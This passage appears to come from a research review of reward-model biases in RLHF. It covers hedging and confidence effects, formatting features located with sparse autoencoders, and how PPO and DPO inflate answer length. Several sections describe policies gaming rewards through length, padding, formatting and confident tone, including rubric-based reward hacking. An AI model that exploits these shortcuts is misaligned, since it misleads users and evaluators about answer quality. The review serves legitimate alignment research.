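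Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the questions. A model counts as getting a question right when it gives the plain correct answer a high score, so any luck in that score also helps the plain answer beat its hedged version. DeBERTa can't tell right answers from wrong ones on these tests, yet after the removal its preference for plain wording still differed by 19 points between the two groups. The difference was 20 to 26 points for the Skywork models. AllenAI's model, at 38 points, is better evidence of an effect beyond luck.

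The test used one hedging phrase and very short answers, so the hedge made up much of the text. To check ordinary answers, the team looked at 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which answer a model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the answers' uncertainty from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the others. Hedging therefore affects the scores of ordinary answers too, though the difference in tone was modest.

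### Stated confidence

Some prompts ask a model for a confidence score as well as an answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to the answers in RewardBench, which pairs good answers with worse ones. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2, whose reward is implicit in its DPO training.

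The scores were random, so they carried no information about which answer was right. When the two answers were identical, whether good or bad, both models favoured the one with the high score. When the bad answer had a high score and the good answer a low one, the models chose the bad answer much more often.

Chat models also stated higher confidence after preference training. Leng and colleagues compared a Llama 3 model before and after PPO, and a Tulu 2 model before and after DPO, on multiple-choice questions. The models' stated confidence scores covered a wide range before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards.

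Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models seemed to favour particular numbers. For each correct answer they found the label that earned the highest reward, then checked whether models favoured higher confidence on the questions they could answer. The rank correlation ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork's Llama-based model.

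Removing the confidence directions from the activations had mixed results. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen model, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the two Llama-based models. Removing only half of each direction left the correlation the same or slightly better. So in some reward models the confidence directions also carry information about whether the answer is right, and removing them completely loses that information.

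### Why no fixed weight on tone works

A small fixed penalty on padding makes sense for right and wrong answers alike. Tone has no such setting. Let c be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be +1 for a plain answer and −1 for a hedged one. This reward follows the ideal ranking:

r = c + 0.5 × c × t

One reward scheme gives 1.5 to a plain correct answer, 0.5 to a hedged correct one, −0.5 to a hedged wrong one and −1.5 to a plain wrong one. A reward that scores correctness (c) and tone (t) separately, r = a × c + b × t, cannot produce this ranking. If t is higher for plain answers, b must be positive for a plain correct answer to beat a hedged correct one, but negative for a hedged wrong answer to beat a plain wrong one.

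The intended concept is calibration, meaning that confidence rises and falls with the chance of being right. In this example, calibration is the product c × t, an exclusive-or problem like the hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. It is harder than theirs because the network has to judge one of the inputs, correctness, from the content. The network can detect tone alone from a few words at the start of the answer.

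A reward model is rarely certain whether an answer is correct. If it assigns probability p to the answer being correct, the expected reward is 3p − 1.5 for the plain version and p − 0.5 for the hedged one, so the plain version scores higher when p is above 0.5. If a confident error scored −3.5 instead of −1.5, the plain version would score higher only when p is above 0.75.

Confident errors probably do more harm than needless hedges. Zhou and colleagues had groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of a quiz with an invented assistant, winning a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When the assistant's tone always matched its correctness, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, the assistant made five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, and players made the right choice only 86% of the time in later rounds, even though the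 tone matched again. A group that saw five needless hedges instead reached 98% in the later rounds.

A confident tone is evidence that an answer is right when the tone depends on what the writer knows and the judge has no better way to check. The 2023 models were right 53% of the time when they used strengtheners and 32% when they used weakeners, so a reward model that knew nothing about the questions would have done well to prefer strengtheners. Confidence is a shortcut when it changes the score of the same answer whether or not that answer is right, or when it outweighs a judgement of the content that the reward model could have made, and both happened with the Skywork models.

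Training on the reward can also turn confident tone from evidence of correctness into a mere shortcut. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and hedges 30% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Its unhedged answers are then right 78% of the time and its hedged ones 39%. If training removes every hedge without changing the answers, unhedged answers are right only 60% of the time, and tone no longer helps readers tell which answers are right.

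Leng and colleagues' repairs put the product of quality and confidence into the reward. One retrains the reward model to prefer a high score on chosen answers and a low score on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is a running mean of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With an average of 1 and a stated confidence of 0.9, a reward of 1.5 rises to 1.9 and a reward of 0.5 falls to 0.1. The formula treats any answer with an above-average reward as good, which is questionable because the Bradley-Terry rule doesn't determine how rewards for different prompts compare.

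On school maths problems, retraining the reward model cut the average gap between a Llama 3 model's stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The method treats the answers raters chose as correct, so if they chose a confident error, the retrained reward model learns to favour high confidence in it. It also trains only the confidence scores a model gives when asked, which may not carry over to when it writes "I'm not sure" unprompted.

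## Where surface features and quality are represented in the network

If reward models rely on length and formatting because these are easy to compute, pretrained networks should represent them before reward training, and reward models should learn to use them more easily than quality. There is good evidence that pretrained networks represent formatting. The evidence about quality is thinner, and it comes from different networks, layers and tests.

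A linear probe needs labels for the feature it looks for, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without any. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B turns a token into 4,096 numbers, and a single number usually helps to represent many things at once. The autoencoder rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + a constant

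The directions d are the same for every text, while the strengths f depend on the token and are nearly all zero. A typical dictionary for this network has 131,072 directions, of which only about 34 to 50 are active on a token in the early layers. Training pushes the sum towards the original activations while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it. They can also switch it off by setting its strength to zero and rebuilding the activations.

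### Formatting features in the first layers

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used ready-made dictionaries of this kind to look for formatting inside reward models. They had GPT-4.1 mini write questions with answers in Markdown, then strip out the markup without changing a word. After filtering, they kept 500 pairs, split evenly across chat, reasoning, maths and code. In one pair, tips for a surprise birthday party appear once with a heading, bullets and bold phrases, and once in plain text. Since the words match, any difference in activations should come from the markup.

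The team averaged each dictionary feature's strength over the tokens of the Markdown and plain versions in each pair, then subtracted the plain average from the Markdown average. They ranked features by the mean difference divided by its variance across pairs, after rescaling both. This places a feature that rises by a similar amount in every pair above one that rises a lot in a few. They kept the top ten of about 1.3 million features in the layers they searched.

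The analysis covered six reward models that all descend from Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries came from the base model, which has had only pretraining. In all six, most of the 100 highest-ranking features were in the first few layers, mainly layers 1 to 3. One in layer 3 responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text, whether in a company announcement or a property listing. Another in layer 0 responds to any double asterisk, whatever its purpose. It makes sense to find such features early, because the markup is explicit in the tokens and takes little computation to detect.

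It is fairly safe to infer that the features Sun and colleagues ranked exist before reward training. The dictionary describes the base model's activations, and it would be unlikely to contain a feature for bold markers if the base model had none. But Sun and colleagues ranked the features on the reward models' activations, so they did not observe them in the base model.

To see whether the reward models used the features, the team switched off the ten and ran RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model has to score a right answer above a wrong one. The test presents the answers in different styles. These are averages over the six models:

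| RM-Bench split | Formatting | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, ten features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right answer better formatted | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | Both formatted alike | 74.1% | 73.1% |
| Hard | Wrong answer better formatted | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Before the ten features were switched off, a well-formatted wrong answer scored higher than a plain right one more often than not. Switching them off raised accuracy on the hard split by 7.3 points on average, with gains between 3.4 and 10.3 points. Accuracy fell on the easy split, where the right answer was the better-formatted one, and barely changed on the normal split. This is the expected pattern if the features represent formatting and little else.

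The features that the team switched off don't account for all of the formatting effect. The accuracy gap between the easy and hard splits was about 42 points before they were switched off and about 30 afterwards. On Skywork's model, the scores on the three splits drew closer together as the team switched off more features, up to 50. The paper also compares the edited models only with untouched reward models, so it lacks a control in which the autoencoder rebuilds the activations with every feature left on. Rebuilding alone shifted rewards by roughly 0.65 to 1.14 in these layers. Accuracy on the normal split stayed stable, which suggests that rebuilding did little harm, but the control would have settled the question.

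The method also worked on a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, where hard-split accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. In a separate test, the team added polite phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, a difference of nine out of 200 pairs, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### What reward models on one base share

The six models share formatting features but rely on them to different degrees. Sun and colleagues found ten features in Skywork's model and switched off the same ten in the other five. Hard-split accuracy rose in all five, by between 1.3 and 28.4 points. Two of the five started their training from Skywork reward models, so they add little independent evidence, but the other three came from AllenAI.

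The 28.4-point gain in AllenAI's Tulu 3 reward model was an overcorrection. Afterwards, the model was more accurate when the right answer was plain (62.3%) than when it was well formatted (54.2%), and its accuracy on evenly formatted answers fell by ten points. The same features evidently functioned differently in this model.

The unmodified scores also support this. All six models come from the same pretrained network, yet the gap between the easy and hard splits ranged from 30 points in one model to 58 in Tulu 3's. Sun and colleagues conclude that format bias comes from shared representations, not from each model's training. Their figures better fit a narrower claim, that the base network supplies the feature and later training determines how much weight it gets.

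Some of that later training comes before the reward stage. AllenAI built two of the six models as counterparts, one from the base model and one from Meta's instruction-tuned version. The gap was 34.5 points in the first and 46.9 in the second. One pair of models can't establish a rule, but the difference is consistent with the idea that learning to write formatted answers makes formatting easier for a reward model to use.

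### The layers nobody searched

The search covered only layers 0 to 9 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. Past layer 9, the dictionaries' errors in reconstructing the reward model's activations grew by orders of magnitude. The finding "mostly in layers 1 to 3" therefore applies only to the first ten layers. The search would have missed a feature at layer 20 that responds to well-organised answers. The reward head reads the last layer, so the formatting signal must somehow reach that layer.

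Sun and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries fail because reward training has changed the upper layers. But they report in their appendix that the errors on the reward model closely match those on the base model. If so, the dictionaries were already poor in the upper layers before reward training, and their failure is not evidence of what the training changed.

### Biases that one direction captures

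Fein and colleagues studied the final-layer activations, which the reward head takes as input. They divided biases into simple and complex according to how well a single direction in those activations captures them. They classed length, expressed uncertainty and answer position as simple. Answer position bias is a tendency to score the same correct option differently depending on where it appears in a list. They classed sycophancy and model style, meaning sensitivity to which chat model wrote an answer, as complex.

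The division rests mainly on the results of removing such directions, but the researchers also ran a separate check called iterative nullspace projection. They fitted a linear classifier to separate two kinds of answer, removed the direction it used, and fitted a new classifier to what remained. If one direction held all the information separating the two kinds, the new classifier should do no better than chance. The scores below give the probability that the classifier ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Each score is an average over the same five reward models used in the maths and hedging tests.

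| Bias | First classifier | After removing its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Answer position | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Model style | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Uncertainty fits the division. Length is almost perfectly readable, but some of it remains readable after removing one direction, with a score of 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model and 0.51 in AllenAI's. Model style doesn't fit the complex group well, because removing one direction leaves it about as unreadable as uncertainty. It is less readable to begin with, but so is answer position in two of the five models.

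For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreeing with a user who was wrong from agreeing with a user who was right, which requires some sense of the correct answer. It was not asked to separate agreement from disagreement. Fein and colleagues interpret its near-chance scores as a sign that both kinds of agreement lie along one direction. If that is right, agreement itself may be as simple a feature as length, and the hard part is telling whether it was deserved. That, like calibration, depends on both a surface feature and correctness.

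All these activations come from networks that had already been through reward training. Fein and colleagues call the part of the reward model below its head the "base transformer", which could be mistaken for the pretrained network. Their results can't show whether a length direction existed before reward training or was created by it. The starting network may matter, since the three Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different networks, and the amount of length left over differed among them (0.59, 0.66 and 0.77), though they also differ in size. Running the same classifiers on the original networks would take little compute and would show whether the length direction was already there.

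### What a frozen network holds about quality

Researchers can test whether a network already represents something about quality by freezing it and training only a small model on its activations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *SparseRM*. They ran preferred and rejected answers through the frozen network and counted how often each dictionary feature was active at the last token of the answers in each group. They kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. They then represented each answer as 256 numbers, each measuring how far its activations point along one feature's direction, and trained a small network with one hidden layer to turn these numbers into a score.

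This reader, trained on 1,000 labelled examples with a frozen Gemma 2 9B, was more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, than four reward models whose training had also adjusted the language model. It also beat most of them on two safety datasets. So the frozen network held information that separates truthful from untruthful answers, and a small reader could learn to use it from few examples.

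This gives some support to the idea that reward training can reuse a concept the network already has, but it doesn't show that the concept came from pretraining. The frozen networks were instruction-tuned, so their developers had already trained them to give good answers. The labels covered truthfulness and safety, which are only part of what raters judge. Some of the 256 features may also track wording. Safe replies to dangerous requests often open with a refusal, so a feature that detects refusal phrases could separate safe from unsafe replies without representing harm.

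Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, tested whether pretrained features help when reward training uses them directly. They trained a dictionary on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in ordinary web text. Then they discarded the layers above, froze the dictionary, and trained the layers below it together with a reward head on top. The reward is a weighted sum of feature strengths, so the weights show which features raise it. Features that GPT-4o described as calculation and ethical considerations had positive weights, while features for offensive remarks and harmful advice had negative ones.

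Replacing the dictionary with a random layer of the same size lowered the overall score on RewardBench 2 from 73.6 to 68.4, so the pretrained features did contribute. The random layer scored slightly higher on the maths portion (64.5 against 63.9), so the gain came from other parts of the benchmark.

The printed examples also make it doubtful that all of these features represent content. The texts that activate the ethics feature include a closing offer to answer further questions, and two of the three examples for calculation are answers that end with the result in a box. A reward that adds points for these features may be rewarding how polite or worked answers usually look. Because the lower layers kept changing during reward training, the experiment also does not isolate what the base network already represented.

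### Represented but unused

A network can represent the intended feature without using it in its output. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues showed this for image and text classifiers in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). One of their tasks used the set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the bird. They scored each classifier by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst, such as waterbirds on land. A network with ordinary training scored 68.8%.

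They then replaced only the last layer, training the new one on held-out photographs in which all combinations were equally common. Worst-case accuracy rose to 91.1%. Since the other layers hadn't changed, their activations must already have contained the information about the bird, and the old last layer had been giving too much weight to the background.

A method designed to resist shortcuts by training on the group with the highest loss scored 90.6%, and 90.0% after its last layer was replaced. Across six tasks, such methods were never more than one or two points ahead of ordinary training once both had new last layers. Most of their advantage had come from weighting features better, with very little from learning better ones.

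Hermann and Lampinen, by contrast, found that shape became harder to decode from the network as training went on. Their networks started from random weights, while those of Izmailov and colleagues were pretrained, and pretraining strongly affected how much a new last layer could recover. Reward models also start from pretrained networks, so Izmailov and colleagues' more hopeful result may be the better guide.

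Researchers could run the same test on a reward model by keeping its body and fitting a new head to pairs in which the longer answer is worse as often as it is better. If accuracy on short correct answers rose sharply, the activations already represented quality and the old head had made too little use of it. If not, either reward training had weakened that representation or the network never had one that a new head could read. The labels would be harder to get than for birds, which anyone can identify with a field guide, because balanced preference pairs require reliable judgements of which answer is better, and raters struggle to make them.

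### Both kinds of feature in one network

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing surface and content features inside a single network. The researchers froze instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and trained a small adapter that could only turn dictionary features up or down at one layer. They trained it on preference pairs, using a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions into groups, including what the paper calls alignment features (honesty, safety and ethics) and style features (Markdown, lists and punctuation).

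The adapter changed the mix of active features. In the smaller model, the share of style features rose by about 155% and the share of alignment features fell by about 44%. The shifts were bigger in the larger model. To see which changes mattered, the team cancelled the adapter's effect on one group of features at a time and measured the preference loss. They also trained new adapters that could not change the style features.

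| Preference loss (lower is better) | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Effect on alignment features cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Effect on style features cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter, style features barred | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Per feature, cancelling the adapter's effect on style raised the loss about 37 times as much as cancelling its effect on honesty and safety in the 2B model, and five to six times as much in the 9B model. The results for adapters that could not use style matter more for the theory that reward models rely on surface features because they are easy to learn. In the 9B model, such an adapter still achieved about 96% of the full adapter's reduction in loss, so other features could fit the preferences almost as well, but training relied on style anyway. In the 2B model it achieved only 70%, so the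 style features were harder to replace.

The adapters damaged the models badly. After training, the 9B model solved none of the school maths problems, compared with 76% before, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. The adapters' effects on such damaged models may not resemble those of ordinary preference training. The sorting was also rough, as the language model and human annotators agreed only moderately. Honesty and ethics are also not the same as the quality of an answer, which may depend on features in neither group, such as knowledge of the subject.

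The experiment measured which features the network learned to use, but not how easily it could have used each one before training. It therefore can't show that the network favored style because style was easier to use.

### Measuring length and quality before reward training

None of these studies measured the availability of both length and quality in the same pretrained network before reward training, though the tools for doing so exist. An experiment could give the same set of answers to several networks that have had only pretraining, including the Llama and Qwen networks that existing reward models are built on.

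Each question should have four answers: short and right, long and right, short and wrong, and long and wrong. For maths problems, Fein and colleagues have already produced all but the long wrong answers. Researchers could then pair the answers so that the longer one is right exactly half the time. For each pair, a probe would learn to predict which answer is longer and, separately, which is right. The description-length method that Lovering and colleagues used, which counts the bits needed to encode each set of labels, would put the two features on one scale.

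The quality labels have to be verified. Length labels contain no errors, but if raters pick the wrong answer 30% of the time, at random, each quality label takes at least 0.88 bits to encode on average, even with a probe that detects quality perfectly. A thousand labels would take more than 880 bits, and quality would look nearly undecodable because of the raters' errors, not the network. For maths answers that a program can check as right or wrong, the minimum is zero.

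The researchers should run the probe on the frozen activations of each layer, and again with the whole network free to change. The frozen version would show at which layer each feature becomes readable, which would test the impression that formatting is represented in earlier layers and quality in later ones. The version with free weights is closer to reward training. A copy of the network with random weights would be a useful control, since an answer's length may be easy to read from almost any network.

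The next step is reward training on pairs whose labels follow the rates in the earlier worked example. Any contribution from length above that example's ideal of 0.62 would be over-reliance. If the cause is that some features take few bits, the excess should be largest in the networks where length took the fewest bits relative to quality. If the excess did not increase as this ratio fell, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, for instance in the loss or the amount of training.

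Maths is the easy case because its answers are clearly right or wrong. The experiment could be extended to code with tests and factual questions with checkable answers. Advice on sleeping better would be harder to include, since no program can check which answer is right. Using several careful judges per pair would reduce the noise in the judgements but not remove it.

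## How training on the reward enlarges a small bias

In Anthropic's HH dialogues, the replies that raters chose averaged 79.6 tokens and the ones they rejected averaged 75.7. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a policy on these choices with DPO. Its answers were about twice as long as either group, so a gap of about four tokens in the data grew to roughly eighty.

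The reward model's over-reliance on length could explain part of this jump. But a policy can write much longer answers even when the reward gives length exactly the weight the raters' choices justify.

### How far the policy moves

The first section gave the formula for the policy that best trades reward against staying close to its starting point:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

A small β, which means a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy, magnifies the raters' preferences. If two answers differ in reward by g, raters choose the higher-scoring one with odds of e^g to 1. A policy that started out equally likely to write either answer will, after training, write the higher-scoring one with odds of e^(g/β) to 1. If β is 1, the policy writes the two answers in the same proportion in which raters choose them. If β is 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, so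 the policy writes an answer 77% of the time when raters choose it 53% of the time. If β is 0.02, the policy writes that answer 99.8% of the time.

Values this low are normal. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02, Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, and Park and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

The same formula gives the change in average length. Suppose the starting policy's answers to a prompt have lengths L that follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s, and that the reward rises by k for every extra token. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(kL/β) adds kL/β to its exponent, and completing the square gives

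−(L − m)² / 2s² + kL/β = −(L − m − ks²/β)² / 2s² + a constant

The result is another bell curve with the same spread and a mean shifted by ks²/β. The shift grows with the square of the spread because a wider distribution has both a larger difference in reward between its short and long answers and more long answers for training to favour.

Suppose the answers average 200 tokens with a spread of 60, and the reward rises by 0.002 per token. The reward also rises by 0.2 per unit of a quality score, which has a spread of 0.3 and is unrelated to length.

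| | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for one spread more | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Shift at β = 0.1 | 72 tokens (1.2 spreads) | 0.18 (0.6 spreads) |
| Shift at β = 0.02 | 360 tokens (6 spreads) | 0.9 (3 spreads) |
| Share of the total gain in reward | 80% | 20% |

At β = 0.02 the average answer grows from 200 tokens to 560. The last row is the same at any β, because a weaker penalty increases both shifts by the same factor. Each feature's gain in reward is its slope times its shift, or (ks)²/β, so a feature that adds twice as much reward per standard deviation contributes four times as much gain.

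The earlier sections covered features that are easy for the reward model to detect. A feature can also be easy for training to increase, which happens when the policy's answers already differ in it and the reward rises with it. Training on a reward model that recognises quality perfectly could still improve quality very little if the answers the policy tends to write are all about equally good.

For the same reason, features that the policy rarely produces spread slowly. The starting model that Zhang and colleagues used put lists in 27% of its answers and bold text in 0.4%. If each feature raised the reward by 0.3, then at β = 0.1 the odds of both would rise by a factor of 20. Lists would then appear in 88% of answers and bold text in only 7.5%, though further rounds of training can increase the share with bold text.

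The worked example treats length and quality as unrelated. If longer answers from the starting policy tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3, then rewarding either one increases both. At β = 0.1, the reward for quality alone adds 11 tokens, so longer answers after training don't prove that the reward favours length. The reward for length alone raises quality by 0.11, more than half the gain from rewarding quality directly.

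The pressure on the policy depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically, and so get the same score on a test of ranking accuracy, but still produce different policies.

Two answers to the same prompt differ in length by d, which has variance 2s². When the slope k is small, the longer answer's chance of winning exceeds one half by about kd/4, so chosen answers are longer than rejected ones by ks² on average, or 7.2 tokens in the example. The shift in the policy's average length is this gap divided by β, so the gap can be used to predict roughly how much longer the policy's answers will become.

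### A reward for length alone

Researchers had already noticed that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of the improvement from PPO came from longer answers. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and the question-answering, technical-forum and dialogue datasets from the first section. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, ran PPO on a supervised fine-tuned model, and compared 500 answers from before and after PPO.

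To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, "A Long Way to Go" sorts the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compares the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. The weighted average of these differences is the reward gain that does not come from a change in length.

| | Question answering | Technical forum | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
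| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain that came with length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

On question answering, almost none of the gain remained among answers of similar length. The forum answers were already near the output length limit before PPO, so they had little room to grow.

Binning by length attributes to length anything that tends to come with it. If PPO taught the model to give two reasons instead of one, the effect of the extra reason is counted as an effect of length. The last row is therefore an upper limit on length's own contribution. Answers from before and after PPO shared few bins in the first two settings, so the researchers repeated the analysis with β tripled to 0.12. The shares were then 85%, 44% and 81%.

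β doesn't affect the shares in the worked example either. The formula is less accurate about the size of the shift, which should fall to a third when β triples. On question answering, the added length fell from 130 tokens to 20, well below a third, and on dialogue it rose from 35 to 38. Evidently these PPO runs, which lasted 150 to 200 steps, did not end at the formula's optimum.

Singhal and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt, and found 0.72 on question answering, 0.55 on the forum data and 0.67 on dialogue. Under the assumptions of the worked example, length's share of the gain is the square of this correlation, which would be 52%, 30% and 45%. The measured shares are in the same order but all much higher. One possible reason is that the formula treats every feature as equally easy for the policy to change. A real network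 can lengthen all its answers with one change, such as adding another sentence before it stops, while improving the content takes a different change for each prompt.

The best-known experiment in the study discarded the learned reward. PPO optimised this instead:

R = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The reward is highest at the target length and falls as answers get shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for question answering, 250 for the forum and 120 for dialogue. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models of the time, then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, with the average length of its answers in brackets.

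| Policy | Question answering | Technical forum | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length, β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The bottom row is evidence that this wasn't simply because the simulated annotators liked longer answers. On question answering and dialogue, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than PPO on length did, but those answers won only about half the time, so training on length had changed something besides length.

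Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty was responsible, since repetitive padding would take the policy far from its starting point. The correlation between length and quality in the worked example suggests how this could work. The policy incurs the smallest penalty for writing more when it writes like the longer answers the starting model sometimes produces, and those may contain more detail. With β at zero, training does not favor detail over padding.

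Training on the learned reward model produced little improvement that these judges could detect beyond what training on word count alone produced. This result concerns the reward models and doesn't establish that people value only length. The judges were language models, and answers were limited to about 256 tokens, a range in which extra words are often useful.

To find the cause, the researchers recorded how confidently each reward model ranked each pair over five passes through the training data. Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs. The confident rankings mostly favoured the longer answer, and so did nearly all the confident mistakes. The researchers think a small set of easy, length-biased pairs dominates training because the models can't learn much from the others. This agrees with the availability account, though confidence during training is not an independent measure of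 availability.

As a check, they trained a reward model on harmlessness labels. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO on that reward did not lengthen the answers. Answers therefore seem to grow longer because the reward rises with length, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

Later work supports the length-only result but also makes it harder to interpret. Verhoeven and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which simple surface measures again replaced a reward model with little loss, and others in which noisy or random rewards did too. If a random reward can replace a reward model, some of the improvement may come from the training procedure, whatever the reward measures.

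In newer reward models, Fein and colleagues measured an average within-prompt correlation of 0.10 between length and reward. Length therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward, compared with 52% for the question-answering model of 2023. A policy trained on one of the newer models would have much less to gain from length alone, at least at the start, though the correlation could be stronger for answers unlike the ones they sampled.

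### Longer answers without a reward model

The formula also applies to DPO, because a DPO policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward. In Singhal and colleagues' three settings, DPO lengthened answers less than PPO did. DPO answers grew from 100 tokens to 164 on question answering, from 203 to 248 on the forum data and from 59 to 68 on dialogue.

Park and colleagues studied the effect in more detail on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the HH dialogues and a set of short summaries of Reddit posts, in which the chosen summary averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected one 35.2. They trained with the three values of β and sampled 256 answers from each policy. Lower values of β gave longer answers, and the average length moved well outside the range of the training data.

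Dividing the length gap in the data by β gives a rough prediction of how much longer answers will become. For the HH dialogues the gap is 3.9 tokens, so the prediction is 39 extra tokens at β = 0.1 and 78 at β = 0.05. The actual growth was faster, and at β = 0.1 answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

The assumption that lengths are normally distributed probably explains some of the shortfall. HH replies have a mean of about 80 tokens and a median below 60, so the distribution has a long tail of lengthy replies that training can favour. An exponential distribution has roughly this shape, and under it the same slope at β = 0.1 about doubles the average length. At β = 0.05 the average has no finite value. In practice it would grow until the reward stopped rising with length or the answer hit the output limit. These calculations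 are crude because they assume that every prompt has the same distribution of lengths and that the reward keeps rising linearly far beyond the data.

Park and colleagues attribute the growth to extrapolation: they conclude that the bias emerges on answers outside the training data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on the policy's own answers.

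Some of that correlation may arise because the implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over the tokens of the answer. On a policy's own answers, the average log-ratio is positive whatever the policy has learned, so longer answers tend to have larger totals. Even a policy that had changed only its spelling would show some correlation. The answer lengths are solid evidence that DPO enlarges the bias, but the correlation is weaker evidence about why.

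Park and colleagues' account of training over time better fits the theory of easily learned features. With GPT-4 as the judge, standard DPO on the HH dialogues reached its best win rate in the first tenth of a pass through the data, when the answers had nearly doubled in length. After that, length and distance from the starting policy kept rising, but the win rate did not. They suggest that DPO first exploits the judge's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn the more complex features that raters cared about.

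To test this, they subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward. In the worked example, this lowers the slope on length from k to k − α, so a penalty of 0.002 would cancel the slope. In DPO, the penalty becomes an extra term in the Bradley-Terry rule, α times the difference in length, so pairs in which the longer answer won have less effect on training. With the penalty, length grew little, the win rate improved through two passes over the data, and the final policy beat the standard one with answers about half as long.

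Policies trained with a length penalty and a weak penalty on distance from the starting point wrote answers as short as those of policies trained with a strong distance penalty, but they moved further from the starting point and won up to 20% more often on the HH dialogues and 15% more on summaries. A strong distance penalty limits changes to every feature, useful or not. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also treats length sensitivity as a property of DPO's training objective and reports a modified version that shortens answers by 10% to 40% while performing better.

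Park and colleagues note that open models had caught up with strong closed ones on AlpacaEval's raw win rates but lagged well behind once the benchmark corrected for length. Nine of the top ten models on a public leaderboard of open models used DPO at the time, so the researchers suspect that many of them had the same problem. They add that John Schulman and others at OpenAI had already linked verbosity to over-optimisation of the reward in 2022.

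### Rubrics that reward more of everything

Some developers now replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Raters' preference for length doesn't enter this reward directly, but answers still get longer during training.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight goes to items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Another 8.6% goes to items about errors or unwanted content. Under such a rubric, an extra sentence may satisfy another item and is unlikely to lose points, so the reward rises with length even though no item mentions length.

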